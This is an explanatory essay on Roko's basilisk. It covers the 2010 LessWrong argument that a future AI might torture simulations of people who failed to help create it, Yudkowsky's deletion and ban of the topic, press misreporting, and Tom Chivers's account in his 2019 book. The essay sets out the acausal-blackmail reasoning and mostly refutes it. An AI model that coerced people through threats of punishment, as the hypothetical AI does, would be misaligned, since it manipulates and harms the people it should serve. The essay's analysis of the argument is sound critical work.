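# Tom Chivers on Roko's basilisk and how the press reported it

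## What was posted on LessWrong in 2010, and why it was deleted

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future artificial intelligence would have reason to punish people who knew of it and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic. In *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), the journalist Tom Chivers argued that the press, especially Slate magazine, misreported both the episode and the beliefs of the rationalists, the community that grew up around the forum.

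A commenter on Roko's post noticed that the argument resembled the basilisk in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that kills whoever looks at it. Another user coined the phrase "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, which is hostile but preserves much of the deleted material. Langford's image is an extreme case of an information hazard, meaning information that can harm people if it spreads. Roko's argument would be one too, if sound, because merely understanding it would put the reader at risk.

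### Roko's argument

Roko used one of Yudkowsky's ideas, timeless decision theory (TDT), to attack another, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. TDT is a theory of choice in which an agent takes account of other agents whose decisions mirror its own, even without causal contact.

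Writers usually explain TDT with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10; if both defect, each gets $1; if only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent considers only what its choice will cause, so each player should defect, since defecting pays more whatever the other does. A player should defect even against an exact copy of itself, although two copies always make the same move and so can only get $10 each or $1 each. An agent using TDT cooperates with its copy because it treats the copy's choice as tied to its own.

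That reasoning does not require the two players to live at the same time. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will exist later, whose source code Alice already knows. Bob's code makes it do things Alice likes if she left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, with no contact between victim and blackmailer.

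Whether the threat works depends on how Bob reasons. If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat fails because Alice has either paid or not by the time Bob runs, so punishing her would change nothing, and she can see from Bob's code that it won't. If Bob follows TDT, it can regard Alice's accurate picture of its code as something like a second copy of itself running in her head. Bob's decision to punish and Alice's prediction of that decision then match, like the moves of the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, and a policy of punishing can seem worthwhile.

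Roko put a CEV-based AI in Bob's place and the people who worried about AI in Alice's. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because people it might have saved die every day. It might therefore have committed itself in advance to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. According to RationalWiki, the AI would punish simulations of these people, so it could punish even those who had died. People who had thought about the argument were in the most danger, because they were best able to model the AI's reasoning. People who had never heard of the problem could expect a pleasant future, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors got "a living hell". Roko agreed that this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian would commit that sort of injustice.

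The post also offered an escape, which explains its title, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky defends, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. So a donor who bought a lottery ticket, resolved to give any winnings to AI research, would win in some branch and pay there what the AI demands. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

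But Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. The clearest evidence is an exchange in the comments, which Rob Bensinger quotes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). A commenter objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute (SIAI), Yudkowsky's research organisation, than donations. Roko replied: "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that would leave an AI unable to threaten the people trying to reduce the risks. Bensinger likens the common misreading to confusing "P implies Q" with "P, therefore Q". Roko asserted that a CEV-based AI would punish people who gave too little, and he took that as a reason against CEV. The lottery scheme does tell donors how to satisfy the AI, though, so a hurried reader could take the whole post for advice to donate.

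### Why the argument fails

Once the AI exists, the people it might punish have already given their money or kept it. Punishing them would use resources and gain the AI nothing. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle when he explained himself on Reddit in August 2014, but he did not think it settled the matter. Anyone who holds that two rational agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without causal contact has already rejected the reasoning behind this objection.

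A stronger objection concerns the victim's policy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI gains 100 if a person complies, loses 1 if it punishes someone, and can accurately predict how each person will respond. The table shows the AI's return.

| The person's policy | AI's policy: punish those who refuse | AI's policy: never punish |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a threat the AI would carry out | 100 | 0 |
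| Always refuses | −1 | 0 |

If a person always refuses, a policy of punishing yields −1 and not punishing yields 0, so the AI has no motive to threaten that person. Yudkowsky gave the same advice in July 2010, writing that people should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail.

The table assumes that the AI can tell refusers from the rest. If it could only threaten everybody at once, refusing would protect nobody in particular. With a share *p* of people giving in, the AI's average return from a threat it carries out is 100*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive if more than one person in 101 complies. But the AI would do better by bluffing, because it would still collect 100 from everyone who gave in and would avoid losing 1 for each person it punished. Its average return would then be 100*p*, and people who lived long before it could not tell a bluff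 from a real threat. The AI would have a reason to actually punish only if those people knew its reasoning well enough to rule out a bluff, as Alice can by reading Bob's code. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge to put themselves in that position even if they tried.

It is also unclear why anyone should fear this AI rather than another. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite demands. RationalWiki reports that by 2020 Roko had come to a similar view. He compared his argument to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, and accepted that the same objection defeats both, since a different god or AI might punish what the first one rewards.

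These objections make the basilisk very implausible, but they don't prove that agents using TDT are safe from blackmail. In 2010 Yudkowsky called refusal the obvious policy, but said a formal proof would have to wait until TDT was better worked out. His paper on the theory put off the formal statement of the algorithm. In updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed afterwards, an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act, which makes steady refusal look natural. That theory also lacked a complete formal statement in 2015. By then nobody had shown that agents using theories of this family give in to blackmail, or shown in general that they don't.

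Part of the trouble is that "blackmail" is hard to define. In December 2010 one LessWrong user admitted to having no formal way of telling blackmail from other kinds of bargaining. Another suspected that people wanted a definition that would make resisting blackmail rational, and saw no reason in game theory to treat such threats differently from other threats. Yudkowsky later gave this open question as his reason for deleting the post.

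### The deletion and Yudkowsky's two explanations

Roko published his post on 23 July 2010, a day after he had written about donors torn between the cause and the people they loved. In March, another contributor, Stuart Armstrong, had already described acausal blackmail as a consequence of TDT. According to RationalWiki, people at SIAI, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something like the basilisk by July. Roko mentioned that one person there had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares".

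Yudkowsky quoted that sentence at the start of his reply and then called Roko an idiot. Much of what followed was in capital letters. He argued that a superintelligence gains a motive to carry out blackmail only if its victims think about it in enough detail, so nobody should think about it in detail, let alone publish the result. He said he was banning the post because it would give people nightmares and would give distant superintelligences a motive to act on their threats. For readers puzzled by the capitals, he added that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

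The post and its comments were gone within four hours. The notice Yudkowsky left in their place, which RationalWiki reproduces, emphasised distress. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify the deletion even if everything in the post were false, "which is hopefully the case".

Bensinger writes that commenters on the post promptly rejected Roko's main points. RationalWiki's editors report that some commenters complained that reading it had made their own punishment more likely, though they also say that the comments contained extensive refutations. These accounts could both be true, and neither Bensinger nor the editors say how many commenters reacted each way. Roko left the forum and removed everything he had written there. When he returned briefly some months later, he said he wished he "had never learned about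 any of these ideas" and put the chance of harm at about one in 500.

Four years later Yudkowsky described his motives differently. In a Reddit passage that Bensinger quotes at length, he said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko out of shock, because Roko believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking it and had promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He had treated that part as a red herring and reacted to the whole class of similar scenarios, because some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections. He saw no reason to leave the post up, however small the chance that it was true, since none of these ideas could do a reader any good.

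Yudkowsky's rejection of Roko's scenario predates the bad press. In his 2010 comment, he never wrote that a CEV-based AI would punish anybody. He was writing about blackmail by "distant superintelligences", and he expected a friendly AI, one that people could trust to do good, to cancel out their threats. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to attempt this kind of thinking knew the necessary detail, and was not sure that he knew it himself. In December 2010, more than three years before Slate took up the story, he wrote on LessWrong that Roko's post "was, in fact, wrong" and that a correctly programmed friendly AI should not be a threat.

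Yudkowsky's accounts from 2010 and 2014 differ on how serious the danger was. In 2010 he spoke of "a genuinely dangerous thought" and banned the post partly to deny superintelligences a motive. By 2014 he saw danger only in a variant nobody had found, and he treated its probability as beside the point. He also gave less weight to the nightmares. The deletion notice had cited psychological damage, but in 2014 he wrote that "nobody has actually been bitten" by the basilisk. He may have meant only that no future AI had acquired a real reason to hurt anyone, which is compatible with some people having lost sleep, but the phrase is odd given that he wrote the notice.

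In July 2010, Yudkowsky probably believed that Roko's scenario was false but that a related one might be true enough to do harm, and the second belief probably alarmed him more than he later remembered or cared to admit. Readers who saw only the capital letters in his reply had little chance of telling the two beliefs apart. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that he should have made it clear that yelling at Roko did not mean agreeing with him.

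### The ban

Deleting the post alone might have drawn little notice, but Yudkowsky also banned the subject, and moderators removed comments about it for years, often without telling the commenters. In December 2010, in an unrelated thread titled *Best career models for doing research?*, a user found that a comment touching on Roko's post had become visible only to its author. Another user called this "kinda creepy".

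One user went much further in protest, vowing to raise existential risk by 0.0001% every time the moderators censored something. The user planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers, which they thought might make some harmful regulation slightly more likely. On 10 December 2010, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user announced that they had carried out the threat 20 minutes after a new deletion. Other members voted the post down heavily. Yudkowsky did not give way, and doing so would have contradicted his recent instruction to everyone on the forum to ignore blackmail.

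The deleted discussions consisted largely of arguments against the basilisk, so the ban hid the rebuttals along with the idea. It also kept members from saying on the site what they thought of it. Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit about two and a half years after the original post, but he didn't explain himself more fully until 2014. When the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk later that year, several members welcomed that explanation in the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, and one wrote that Yudkowsky should have given it earlier. Another argued that he couldn't fairly complain that people learned the story from RationalWiki when he had prevented them from learning it on LessWrong. The ban ended in October 2015, when the forum put up its own page on the subject, after outsiders had been telling the story for almost five years.

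## What Slate and other outlets said the rationalists believed

The outsiders' version began on RationalWiki, a volunteer-run site that debunks pseudoscience and crank beliefs. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking paragraph about an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to protect everyone's sanity. The editor did not name anyone who held the idea, but added, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, preserves the paragraph. According to that page, the editor had inferred the belief from Yudkowsky's comments.

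RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article, which became the main source on the affair while the ban lasted. RationalWiki's editors explain in *Roko's basilisk* that distressed LessWrong readers had been emailing them for help with an idea the forum refused to discuss. The editors added a section of rebuttals and calming advice. RationalWiki made fun of LessWrong, but it was now one of the few places where a worried member could read the case against the basilisk. The emails suggest that more than one person was upset, but the editors don't say how many people wrote, and those who weren't worried had no reason to.

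The article's description of the basilisk changed over time. A copy from February 2013 opens with a neutral account of an AI that might punish those who fail to help it. By October 2015 the opening described the basilisk as an argument people used to win converts and even donations. By March 2021 the editors had dropped that claim and wrote that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk as true, although both advocated "almost all of the premises that add up to it".

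Other writers covered the basilisk before Slate did. In July 2012 Nitasha Tiku wrote about New York's futurists for BetaBeat, the technology site of the *New York Observer*. She repeated a rumour that the forum had removed the thread after a reader had a nervous breakdown. The science fiction writer Charles Stross blogged about the basilisk in February 2013. He objected that people alive today would play only a very indirect part in creating such an AI, and that punishing them would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him.

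Members could see that the ban would hurt LessWrong's reputation. In *Open thread, February 15-28, 2013* (2013), one user asked where to turn with mental health problems that the forbidden post had triggered. In the same thread Gwern, a prominent pseudonymous member, complained that critics could not miss the ban when they looked at LessWrong's history, and that it made the forum look like a religion. Gwern had wanted the annual community survey to ask about the basilisk, so that members could tell critics that, say, 98% of them opposed the censorship. Another user then ran a quick poll in the thread, and about 30% of those who answered supported the censorship. The poll was tiny and unrepresentative, but it suggests that even well-informed members were guessing about one another's views.

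In June 2014 a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, opened with sentences that match RationalWiki's article almost word for word. The poster wrote that some people had suffered "serious psychological distress" and that some members were trying to erase the evidence from which a future AI could reconstruct them. Slate covered the story a month later.

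### David Auerbach's article

Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", by its technology columnist David Auerbach, on 17 July 2014. In the subtitle, which appears in the reference list of the academic article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Slate asked why "techno-futurists" were so freaked out. That wording takes the fear for granted and attributes it to a whole class of people. The phrase does not occur in the body of Auerbach's article, and columnists often don't write their own subtitles.

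Auerbach himself was more careful. He wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members" held the beliefs the basilisk requires, and he told everyone else that it posed no threat to them. He also explained that Yudkowsky censored the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he believed the basilisk existed or ever would. That is a fair summary of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, and much fairer than the anonymous paragraph on RationalWiki.

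His account of timeless decision theory (TDT) is less reliable. He explained it through Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in which a being that predicts people almost perfectly offers someone two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if the being predicted that the person would take the opaque box alone. Under causal decision theory, the person should take both boxes because the money is already in place, but people who reason this way usually leave with $1,000. An agent using TDT takes only the opaque box and usually leaves with $1 million.

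Auerbach then recast the basilisk as a being that offers a choice of boxes and wants people to take both, one of which commits them to helping create it. The LessWrong wiki puts a "[sic]" after his phrase "two-box deal", presumably because TDT is known for advising people to take one box. This slip is minor, but Auerbach made a larger mistake about what TDT commits a person to. He wrote that thinking about such a trade makes it more likely to happen for anyone committed to the theory, since an AI that saw blackmail working would use it. This is true of people who would give in, but Yudkowsky, who invented the theory, had told members in 2010 to ignore all blackmail of this sort.

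The same gap appears when Auerbach describes who is at risk. He says the basilisk is dangerous only to people who believe all the preconditions *and* commit themselves to the deal. In the next sentence he drops the second condition, concluding that the basilisk is "quite literally forbidden knowledge" because some members believe the preconditions. A member could accept TDT, expect a superintelligence and think that a simulation of oneself is oneself, and still refuse the deal. Auerbach gave no example of a member who had accepted it.

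He could have named someone who took the idea seriously. According to RationalWiki, Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, told fellow neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic online movement) in December 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take it seriously. The remark only just supports "at least some", because Anissimov had left the institute by then and taking an idea seriously is not the same as accepting it.

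Auerbach's worst error concerns the harm done to readers. He wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had already given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko had mentioned one person's nightmares. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky indicated that more than one user had been harmed, but he didn't mention nightmares or breakdowns. In his angry comment, he mentioned nightmares only as something he wanted to prevent. He is not known to have written in 2010 that anyone was close to a breakdown.

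Yudkowsky's comment began by quoting Roko's sentence about the nightmares, so readers could easily attribute them to Yudkowsky. In 2015 a LessWrong user who had the text of the comment made the same mistake while arguing about Yudkowsky's motives, and another member had to point out that the words were Roko's. The claim about a breakdown is harder to explain. Auerbach may have picked it up from the rumour in BetaBeat or simply exaggerated.

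Auerbach also suggested that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism", a phrase he credited to a friend. Strictly, the remark is about believers, not LessWrong's members in general. But he offered no evidence for it, and it encouraged readers to blame a philosophical mistake on a disability. One LessWrong commenter, who seems to have known something of the person most upset by the basilisk, had the impression that this person wasn't autistic but was prone to anxiety and obsession.

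He objected mainly to the forum's leaders. He wrote that he worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", and he expected nothing good to come from combining messianic ambition with plenty of money. A reader can share that worry without believing that anyone at LessWrong feared the basilisk.

LessWrong's moderators did not help their case. Some months later, a member of its official Facebook group reported that the group had expelled a number of people without warning, including several who had taken part in threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller explanation that summer, but it was deep in a Reddit discussion. In the November 2014 thread *Todays xkcd*, one user complained that an official position buried in comments could hardly compete with "a well-formatted (even if misleading) article".

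### The moral that Roko had not drawn

Business Insider's version, published in August 2014, ended with the moral "You better help the robots make the world a better place", because otherwise they will kill you. The website Outer Places likewise reported that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an all-powerful AI. Roko had in fact argued that nobody should build such an AI.

Many writers also turned the danger into a joke at the reader's expense. The MetaFilter post warned newcomers that it might have put a perfect future simulation of them at risk of eternal torture. A writer on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing told readers that their chances of eternal punishment had just gone up, then compared the arrangement to the deal most religions offer. Writers who plainly believed none of this had good reason to repeat the warning, because it made a better opening than the decision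 theory. For the story to work, they also needed people who took the warning seriously, and LessWrong's members were the obvious candidates.

Rob Bensinger replied to this coverage in October 2015, in the LessWrong post that also announced the end of the ban. He was working for MIRI, the new name of Yudkowsky's institute, so he was defending his employer's best-known researcher. Commenters credited him with the new wiki page, so the page and his post are not independent sources. Still, he called Yudkowsky's handling of the affair a bad strategy and put much of the blame for the rumours on the ban.

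In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger objected that Auerbach had not addressed how many forum members, if any, believed in the basilisk. Anyone with a few points of karma, the forum's measure of reputation, could post there, so Roko's post did not show that anyone else agreed with him. Bensinger also noted that RationalWiki's editors had called the basilisk an argument "used" to attract support without ever citing a person who used it that way, and that other sites then repeated the claim. He considered this serious because trying to extort money with a bad argument is much worse than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

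Chivers also complained about the tone of the coverage. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about problems like Newcomb's, but he thought the jokey articles in Slate and on RationalWiki could leave readers thinking that only the commenters on one odd forum cared about such problems.

Some members thought that Bensinger had been too easy on LessWrong. One agreed that almost nobody had accepted Roko's argument as he presented it, but said that many had found something similar plausible. On this view, critics could fairly have mocked LessWrong for finding the basilisk plausible, but not for believing in it. The main disagreement was over what Yudkowsky had thought. Bensinger said he would be very surprised if Yudkowsky had given even a 5% chance that a realistic quick fix could make Roko's argument work on humans, and he suspected that the ban came more from anger than from fear.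 The member guessed that Yudkowsky gave about a 10% chance to some workable version, and asked how anger could explain a ban that lasted for years.

The critic had the stronger argument. Anger might explain one deletion, but hardly five years of them. Yudkowsky might also have kept the ban because he didn't want to back down, as Gwern had alleged in 2013. But the argument was only about Yudkowsky's reasons, so it can't show that the members he moderated shared his estimate. Many of them had opposed the ban from the start.

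Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky ought to have believed Roko's argument, because he and his institute had more or less endorsed its assumptions. These were that a future AI can punish even the dead, is a utilitarian, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If all three hold, the commenter wrote, the argument is "fundamentally correct". Bensinger replied with the usual case for refusing blackmail and added that no assumption about utilitarian ethics shows that torture would be the AI's best option.

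Auerbach and RationalWiki's editors both reasoned that people who held the premises must fear the conclusion. Even if the logic were sound, it would only show what members should have believed, and people often respond to an absurd conclusion by giving up a premise. One participant in the 2015 discussion said that if a philosophical framework led to the basilisk, that was a reason to reject the framework.

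Some hostile writers doubted that the forum was terrified. Elizabeth Sandifer, a severe critic of Yudkowsky who wrote *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, said that few people were frightened and that Yudkowsky did not believe the argument. Her view carries particular weight because she had no interest in protecting his reputation. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (Freethought Blogs, 2020) described the basilisk as a meme for mocking LessWrong, or technology enthusiasts generally, and acknowledged that it wasn't clear how seriously anyone had taken it.

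### From nightmares to "nervous breakdowns"

In October 2021, LessWrong users argued over a Wikipedia sentence saying that, according to Yudkowsky, the basilisk had given some readers nervous breakdowns. By then, the claim about harm had appeared in several versions.

| Year | Account | Who was harmed | Harm | Authority given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Roko's post | One person at SIAI | Terrible nightmares | Roko |
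| 2010 | Deletion notice | "At least some readers" | Psychological damage | Yudkowsky |
| 2012 | BetaBeat | One reader | Nervous breakdown | Rumour |
| 2014 | Slate | Several users | Nightmares, near breakdown | Yudkowsky |
| 2021 | Wikipedia | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns | Yudkowsky |

A former Wikipedia administrator said in the discussion that none of the three sources cited for the sentence supported it. The administrator traced it to BetaBeat's rumour, which they took to be a garbled version of Roko's remark about nightmares. Slate's sentence seems a closer source, since it already mentioned several victims and named Yudkowsky as the authority.

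Another participant said the sentence could stay until someone found a specific denial by Yudkowsky that such reactions had played any part in his decision. The administrator replied that this reversed Wikipedia's rules, under which an editor needs good evidence to add a claim, not to remove one. Yudkowsky could not honestly have issued so broad a denial anyway, given his own deletion notice, and only the claim about breakdowns was unsupported.

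Wikipedia's editors have since added some balance to their article *Roko's basilisk*. A copy from March 2026 includes Gwern's remark that only a few members seemed to take the idea very seriously. But Slate's claim about nightmares and breakdowns still circulates. In July 2026, the West Coast Stat Views blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quoted Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, repeating it. Brown took his description of the basilisk from Chivers's book.

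## How Chivers told the story in 2019

Tom Chivers, whose book Brown quoted, is a science journalist who had worked for the *Daily Telegraph* and BuzzFeed UK. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, for the *Telegraph*. He later recalled that most of the media had compared the book to the *Terminator* films, and that some rationalists emailed him because he seemed to have understood it. He began reading Yudkowsky's essays and Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In 2016 he spoke to Yudkowsky for an article about AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a literary agent then suggested he write a book.

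The book's original title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. Many people misread it, and Paul Crowley, a rationalist who helped Chivers with his research, complained that "loads" of them expected a book about how AI is good. The paperback was retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* because a new editor thought the book was more about the community than about AI. Chivers suspected that disappointing sales were also part of the reason. The new subtitle included the phrase "the Geeks Who Are Trying to Save Humanity's Future", according to his agents, Janklow & Nesbit, in *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021).

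Most of the book explains the rationalists' ideas about reasoning and the case for worrying about AI. None of the 42 chapter titles listed at Barnes & Noble includes the basilisk. Chivers collected the criticisms of the community in a part called "Dark Sides", which takes up about 30 of the book's roughly 270 pages.

Chivers based the book on conversations with rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere, and on their extensive online writing. His access was limited. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Book Review* (2019) that Yudkowsky apparently agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype. Alexander was standoffish too, but Crowley looked after Chivers at meetings. Chivers described himself as being on the fringe of the community.

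### The explanation and what it rests on

In the lines that West Coast Stat Views reproduces from Brown, Chivers first gives the threat in the AI's own voice. If you work to bring it about as fast as possible, it won't make a perfect copy of your mind and torture it "for billions of subjective years". He then explains in brackets why you should care what happens to the copy: it would essentially be you, so making it amounts to bringing you back to life. Finally, he points out how strange it is that "a thing that doesn't exist yet may be blackmailing you from the future".

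This is simpler than what Roko wrote. Roko's AI wanted money from people who knew about existential risks, whereas the AI in Chivers's version wants "you" to work on creating it. The step about copies matters more than its brackets suggest, because someone who thinks that a copy is a different person might still be sorry for it but would no longer be under threat. Chivers introduces this step with "The argument is that", so he is reporting the reasoning and not endorsing it. According to the blurb, reproduced in Live Forever Club's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, readers will find out why "we probably don't need to worry" about an AI that resurrects and tortures us.

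Chivers had no first-hand knowledge of the events of 2010, because he first came into contact with the rationalists four years later. By then anyone could read copies of the deleted post, and Yudkowsky and Bensinger soon published their explanations. Yudkowsky could have added the most. But if he was willing to discuss only technical matters, Chivers could have asked him whether an AI would have any reason to carry out such a threat, but could hardly have asked why the ban was still in force years after the post. The book is therefore weak independent evidence about Yudkowsky's motives, the part of the story on which the documents conflict most. Any agreement on them between the book and LessWrong's own wiki page would not amount to two independent accounts.

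Chivers was better placed to report what rationalists were like in the late 2010s, since he met many of them and watched how they reacted to hard questions. But the people he met were willing to talk to a journalist, and he often met them through a friendly member. He would have had difficulty finding anyone the basilisk had frightened away from the community that way.

### Cults and journalists

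The basilisk looks so much like a religious doctrine that it invites the charge that the rationalists are a cult. Chivers gave that charge one of the longest chapters in the book, "Are they a cult?", and called the next one "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth". People may worry about AI for quasi-religious reasons and still be right to worry. The second title fits the approach Aaronson admired in Chivers, who asked whether an idea was true before asking what sort of person believed it.

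That approach works well for the question of whether AI is dangerous. It helps less with the basilisk, where the dispute is about what people believed and felt, because people could have been afraid of Roko's argument even if it fails.

Chivers's chapter on feminism covers a similar dispute, over a blog comment. In 2014 Aaronson commented on his own blog that, as a young man, he had been terrified that women would see him as a sexual abuser. Chivers quotes from the comment, explains that it came during a long and courteous discussion with a woman, and calls it "thoughtful and rather sweet". He then quotes a feminist blogger who had called it "a yalp of entitlement". Readers can compare her description with some of Aaronson's own words, even if they end up agreeing with her.

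Chivers thought the community's bad reputation came partly from its own openness. As Aaronson summarises him, misogynists and white nationalists gathered on rationalist forums because people there would debate them politely when other sites would have banned them, and rationalists acquired some of their stigma. The same openness hurt LessWrong in the case of the basilisk, when outsiders mistook one man's post for the forum's view.

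Chivers thought that rationalists and journalists get on badly because many rationalists lack a social filter. They say something because it seems true to them, get a hostile reaction, and come to see journalists as another source of hostility. He did not blame them for this, and thought it was probably wise to start out suspicious of journalists.

Chivers returned to the subject in March 2021, when he took questions on the effective altruism forum. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and the movement overlaps heavily with the rationalists. Chivers wrote that many journalists find effective altruism wise and sensible, and many dismiss it as "neckbeard rationalist techbros". He agreed with the first group, but guessed that most journalists had never heard of it. He mainly advised finding reporters who could be trusted not to write a "ha ha look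 at the weirdos" piece. He was reluctant to list the movement's mistakes with the press, because he had recently got things "so badly wrong" himself over Scott Alexander and the *New York Times*.

He also made a more practical suggestion, that researchers who want to avoid misleading headlines start a paper with a list of what it does not show. He cited research by Chris Chambers at Cardiff, which found that such statements prevent misunderstandings without reducing press coverage. Roko's post could have benefited from such a list, since some outlets later drew the opposite moral from it.

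### Was he too sympathetic?

Aaronson called the book "a triumph". He knew of almost no other outsider who had judged the rationalists' ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He predicted the main criticism would be that Chivers understood the rationalists so well and agreed with them so often that he must be a "closet rationalist" without any detachment. Aaronson answered that Chivers kept challenging the people he met, often with objections that would have refuted their views if the objections had held up. Chivers thanked him in the comments for seeing so clearly what he was trying to do. But Aaronson was hardly neutral. The book defends him, and he wrote in the same review that he had drawn closer to the rationalists, partly because the row over his comment had taught him who his friends were.

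Peter McCluskey, mostly an insider among the rationalists since 2012, reviewed Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He usually avoids books by science writers, and was surprised by how much Chivers had read and how careful he was to write only about what he understood. McCluskey often found himself thinking "that's close, but not quite right", though he mostly blamed the rationalists for explaining themselves badly.

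One of McCluskey's corrections bears on the basilisk. Chivers had written that Yudkowsky and the rationalists were "thoroughgoing utilitarians". McCluskey replied that the leading rationalists mostly judge actions by their consequences but avoid committing to anything as specific as utilitarianism, and that they mostly accept being uncertain about which moral theory is right. Roko's argument relied on utilitarian reasoning, so a reader who believed Chivers would think the rationalists were closer to Roko's premises than they were. This mistake made them look worse, which one would not expect from a writer who was partisan in their favour.

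McCluskey ended by wishing that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and called Chivers's book a close substitute. He meant this as praise, though a sceptic could quote it as a criticism of the book.

Reviewers with less of a stake in the community were less enthusiastic, or at least noticed Chivers's sympathy for it. Steven Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, a review for the *Spectator*, called the account "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". He preferred a new book by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, whom he introduced as "not among the cultists". Chivers's chapter on cults evidently had not persuaded Poole to drop the word, though he did allow that even a cult could be right about a danger such as an asteroid. A reader called topperfalkon gave the book four stars on the review site StoryGraph and described its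 introduction to the rationalists as "a largely sympathetic take". David Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, found it "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical", but he shares the rationalists' worry about AI and often quotes Yudkowsky in his talks.

There is a stronger case for the charge than the one Aaronson answered. Chivers relied on Crowley and also came to know Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which holds workshops on the community's methods. He later said that when he disagreed with either of them, his first reaction was that he was probably wrong. That is risky for a reporter, who is supposed to test what they tell him, though it may be a sensible way to treat two clever friends. A review quoted in Hachette's *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* picks out the moment when he tells the head of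 CFAR, "I'm scared for my children". He has also said that one aim of his journalism is to persuade readers that a view they reject isn't wrong or evil to hold, which gives him a reason to look for its most reasonable version. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), he sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day think Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong saved the world.

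But he did not agree with the rationalists on everything. His donations to effective altruist causes go to malaria and deworming charities, through the charity evaluator GiveWell, and not to AI safety. He thinks his money makes more difference there, and he has a doubt about the argument for AI safety, which he explains with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with far more money in it, and when you don't believe him, he raises the offer. If the wallet holds $100 and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance he will keep his word, a simple expected value calculation says you should hand it over once he promises more than $100 billion. Chivers finds this silly and sometimes wonders whether work on existential risk makes the same mistake, though he is glad that some people do it. One reader objected that the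 term "Pascal's mugging" is meant for probabilities far smaller than those people usually give for an AI disaster. The worry applies more strongly to the basilisk, an argument that relies on an enormous punishment to make up for a tiny probability.

His sympathy probably had more effect on whom he trusted than on how he explained their arguments. Readers can check his explanation of the basilisk against Roko's text, but they can't check his impression of how calm or frightened the community was, so the charge of excessive sympathy is more convincing there.

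### How Brown used the passage

In 2026 Carl Brown quoted Chivers's explanation while attacking the idea of an all-powerful AI. He was writing partly about Yudkowsky as co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Brown wrote that predicting humanity's future was only the beginning of the powers such an AI was supposed to have. He introduced Chivers's passage as being about "a future AI called 'Basilisk'". After quoting it, he wrote "I only wish I were kidding" and called the belief "even more unhinged than it sounds".

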